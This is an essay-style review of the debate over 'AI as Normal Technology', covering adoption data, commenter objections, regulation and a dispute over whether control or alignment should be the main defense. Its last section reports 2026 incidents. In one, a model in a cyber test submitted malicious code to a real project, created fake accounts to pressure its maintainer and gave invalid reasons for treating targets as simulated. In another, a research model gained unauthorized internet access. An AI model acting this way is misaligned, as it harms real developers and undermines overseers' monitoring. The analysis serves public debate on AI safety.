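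Workers have also adopted AI faster than their employers, as Alexander would expect. According to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work that November. But employers still influence how much workers use it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that adoption in the United States and Europe was closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), employees whose managers actively supported AI were nearly twice as likely to use it frequently. Some managers probably encourage AI because it already suits the work, so encouragement may not explain the whole difference.

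The St. Louis Fed also found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, even among people doing similar work. This supports the essay's point that learning takes time, but also suggests that adoption could speed up as more workers get past the first few months.

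## What did commenters make of the word "normal" and of the risks?

The commenter who called Narayanan and Kapoor level-headed also made the sharpest objection to their framing, questioning why they combined description, prediction and prescription under the word "normal". The commenter argued that AI changes so fast that even describing it is hard, and that predictions should change with new information. Combining the three, in the commenter's view, would "lock in a narrative" and cause needless confusion.

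Another reader apparently replied that an average describes past data and also serves as a simple forecast. The critic agreed but didn't see how this answered the objection. It doesn't really, because a slogan, unlike an average, doesn't change as new data comes in.

Narayanan and Kapoor do have a reason to connect prediction with prescription. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they stress that human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in AI 2027, and call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction." In their view, AI remains a tool partly because people insist on keeping it one. But this makes the prediction hard to refute, because if AI escaped human control in 2035, a defender could say that governments hadn't followed the advice.

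The critic's advice is most useful for the essay's policy section. Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures that they expect to help whatever AI turns into, such as protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government and setting up early warning systems. They separate these from measures such as releasing open models, which would help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing this second group cautiously and being ready to change course. Someone who stops believing the prediction should therefore keep most of the policies and reconsider only the second group, but this is hard to see when "normal" is the label for both the prediction and all the policies.

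### "AI as Technology"

One commenter accepted "normal" only in the sense that "life goes on," since fast travel, instant communication and control over family formation had transformed how people live. Narayanan and Kapoor had meant much the same. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they conceded that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They kept "normal" because they didn't think the plainer title would show that they were offering an alternative to the "exceptionalism" of people who expect superintelligence.

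They also explained that the title has no "a" before "normal" because they were only recommending that people treat AI of every kind like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They didn't mean that AI's effects would be predictable. AI companions and "AI psychosis," a harm they linked to chatbots that flatter their users, had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized.

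This clears up the meaning, but most people who hear the phrase will never read the guide. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors review recent scholarship, expected the label to cause "constructive misinterpretation" and thought it might become as famous as "Surveillance Capitalism." The plainer title would probably have annoyed fewer readers but also attracted fewer. Another commenter, who found the essay's prose overblown, accurately summarized one passage without needing the word "normal": society and institutions shape the future slowly, and AI doesn't do it alone.

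### Two replies

In the reply almost certainly written by Narayanan or Kapoor, the writer gave as an example of an admitted mistake their former belief, since repudiated, that worrying about superintelligence distracts from more immediate harms. The essay still ranks everyday harms to society above catastrophes, but one can think that inequality deserves more effort without thinking that people who study superintelligence hinder that work. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend joint projects between researchers with opposing worldviews.

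"AI as Normal Technology" claims that keeping control of AI doesn't require drastic policy interventions. In another reply, a commenter who was probably also one of the authors explained that "drastic" meant ideas like banning open-source or open-weight AI out of fear of superintelligence. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a government can't recall it after release.

Ownership also came up in a side argument, apparently about whether a technology needs a good open-source version to become normal. One commenter imagined a company buying the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, and charging users for every process they ran. Another replied that spreadsheets had become normal long before a good open-source one existed. Spreadsheets show that a technology can spread widely under private ownership, but the Linux example is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's concern.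 They argue that restricting open models would concentrate the market, so that a flaw in one dominant model would expose every product built on it, much as worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

### Which risks matter most

Narayanan and Kapoor think that accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment could all be catastrophic, but expect control and resilience to handle them. They start by distinguishing capability from power. They accept that AI will probably become more capable, and see the danger as capable systems acquiring power and people then losing control of them. They would rather keep AI systems from gaining that power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that this is possible, so they concentrate on alignment.

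Engineers already have many ways to do this. They can give a system access only to the data and tools that its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and make its actions reversible. Unreliable AI is bad for business, so companies have a reason to prevent accidents, and regulators can step in where that isn't enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defenses outside the model to counter misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling something or trying to steal passwords. Training it to refuse hinders honest users, and determined criminals find a way around the restriction. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message.

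Narayanan and Kapoor's example of misalignment is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. A more worrying system would behave well in tests and badly later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect deception.

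The remaining harms come from people and organizations that use AI to pursue their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor mention inequality, concentrated power, lost trust and a declining free press, and compare these harms with the harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. They argue that if AI is normal, these risks "become far more important than the catastrophic ones."

One commenter copied this passage into the thread, including its comparison with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative risks, in which AI gradually creates vulnerabilities and weakens political and economic institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also want attention to shift toward gradual harm, but they say Kasirzadeh's gradual scenario still depends largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers,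 while their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism." They also doubt that such harm would threaten humanity's existence.

A commenter who agreed that AI amplifies existing trends was less reassured. This commenter argued that people use technologies of abundance while still thinking in terms of scarcity, and that military robots, nuclear weapons or plagues could "doom us all" as a result. The essay doesn't rule this out. If AI amplifies existing conflicts, it may amplify wars too, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

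### "Arms races are an old problem"

Another objection was to the essay's section "Arms races are an old problem," which a commenter thought made no sense for self-improving AI with military uses. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the tradeoff between innovation and regulation as a recurring dilemma for "the regulatory state," but the commenter pointed out that a single state can't settle a race between countries. That would take an international agreement, and there are few precedents. The commenter's examples were bans on chemical weapons and genetic engineering.

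Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer about companies. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and airlines once sacrificed safety to compete, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its license, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, because its harms are much harder to trace to a particular product.

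Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is weaker for countries. They argue that accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them, so governments have little reason to compete by neglecting safety, and that this is why there was a race for nuclear weapons but not for nuclear power. The commenter, however, was worried about the weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to win, although they saw no sign of this in 2025. In AI 2027, China is only months behind when OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down, so "AI as Normal Technology" sets aside the situation that drives that scenario.

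Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives further reasons to expect little from treaties. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should invest in resilience, but preparing better for an attack doesn't remove the pressure on each country to build the weapon first.

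### Will people use the essay against useful rules?

A commenter described the EU AI Act as quality assurance for business processes that run at scale. Rules for making medicines work the same way, applying equally to a person preparing one patient's dose and a factory making ibuprofen. The commenter predicted that people would cite the essay against rules like the Act just because they had "AI" in the name.

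The explanation of "drastic" was probably an answer to this comment. It makes clear what the authors meant, but a lobbyist could still find useful passages in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and diffusion a "false tradeoff," and cite an American law from 2000 that helped online commerce by making electronic signatures valid. But they also call concerns about onerous rules for high-risk AI credible, and they object to labeling entire fields such as insurance or hiring high-risk. Jotwell read their argument as not applying to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or labor displacement.

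By 2026 the dispute had moved to stronger measures. The journalist Derek Thompson, who called the debate about "normal" "so much more than a war over a word," accepted the essay's economics but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they didn't turn themselves into "fighter jets and coronaviruses." Kapoor and Narayanan replied, in the follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a measure is more extraordinary the more it does the following:

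- restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm
- limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order

An emergency ban on open-weight models would do all three. The commenter's example, the EU AI Act, is partly precautionary, but it went through ordinary legislation, so it falls well short of what "AI as Normal Technology" opposes.

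In the follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before doing damage. Safety then depends on whether defenders can keep up, and they admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected and that governments have done little about it. That is a serious weakness in a policy built on resilience, though they argue that restricting models would give defenders at most a few more months.

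### Stolen work and "computer says no"

One commenter wrote that LLMs could not be normal because their makers had shown "blatant disregard for the ownership rights of everyone in the world." The commenter doubted that any earlier invention had taken so much without punishment, but would happily use a model that was trained on responsibly gathered data and ran on a home computer.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a normal technology to do plenty of harm in the hands of companies seeking profit, so this objection doesn't defeat their argument. It would if "normal" meant acceptable. They call many of the deals between AI companies and publishers exploitative, propose mandatory negotiations overseen by a regulator, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund the arts and journalism. The commenter also asked for a historical precedent and how society had responded to it. The essay doesn't give one for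 copying on this scale, which is a gap in an argument that relies so much on history.

Another commenter feared that AI would help powerful people avoid responsibility, because people can trace how a system based on explicit logic reached a decision, but nobody can follow the probabilities inside an LLM. An official could then deprive someone of freedom or resources and just say "computer says no". The commenter suspected that this was why it mattered so much to get technicians hooked on AI first, since they would have to install it everywhere else.

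The suspicion about technicians fits poorly with the surveys from 2025 and 2026, in which workers adopted AI faster than their employers. The point about responsibility is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and organizations will remain in control of AI, which does little to reassure someone whose complaint is about those people. An official can also blame a simple formula for a decision if nobody has the right to inspect the formula or appeal. Audits and transparency rules, which the essay supports, would help whether the official used AI or a formula.

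### Scott Alexander on control and speculative risk

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander disputed how slowly AI would spread and also discussed the catastrophic risks. In AI 2027, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through, but Alexander, like his colleagues in the joint statement, doesn't expect such controls to hold against superhuman AI.

To explain why, Alexander borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password will probably stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. Ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders can trust some of their own tools, most attackers have limited resources, and the law will still be in force after an attack. None of this would hold against a hostile superintelligence. Spy agencies face opponents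 more like that one, so they also worry about whether their own agents are loyal, which Alexander treats as the equivalent of alignment.

The comparison is a good reason not to rely on control alone, but a weaker reason to make alignment the main defense, because spy agencies also limit what each employee can see in case someone is disloyal. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought he had talked past them. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they maintained that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard." They argued that many limits lie outside the AI system, but this leaves open what happens if those limits are software that a more capable system could break into.

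Alexander also objected to the essay's category of speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until new measurements settled the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen. They classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative, like the asteroid.

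Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, replied that the distinction doesn't hold up. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 percent, and learning a single fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change them greatly. Even if the distinction did hold, he thought it would be dangerous to set speculative risks aside, as some people did in early March 2020 when they dismissed a COVID pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions.

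Alexander acknowledged that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell policymakers to ignore such risks in their essay, and their recommendations suggest the opposite. They want more research to reduce uncertainty, which is how astronomers responded to the asteroid. Their disagreement with Alexander is about restrictions. They don't want governments to limit people's freedom based on probabilities they consider little more than personal judgments, while Alexander would act on the best available guess because better evidence may come too late. The COVID example supports him only partly, since by March 2020 the virus was already spreading and people could count the cases.

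### Two incidents in 2026

Both sides could find support in an incident from July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI also reported that monitoring had flagged suspicious traffic and that staff began investigating within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that these defenses didn't depend on the model's alignment, and that the test conditions were far more permissive than public use.

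Alexander could point to the follow-up experiments by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, which could make monitoring harder. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

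From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, described new precautions, including training without live internet access and a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of outside control. But the model gained access while still in research, which does not fit well with the claim in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it.
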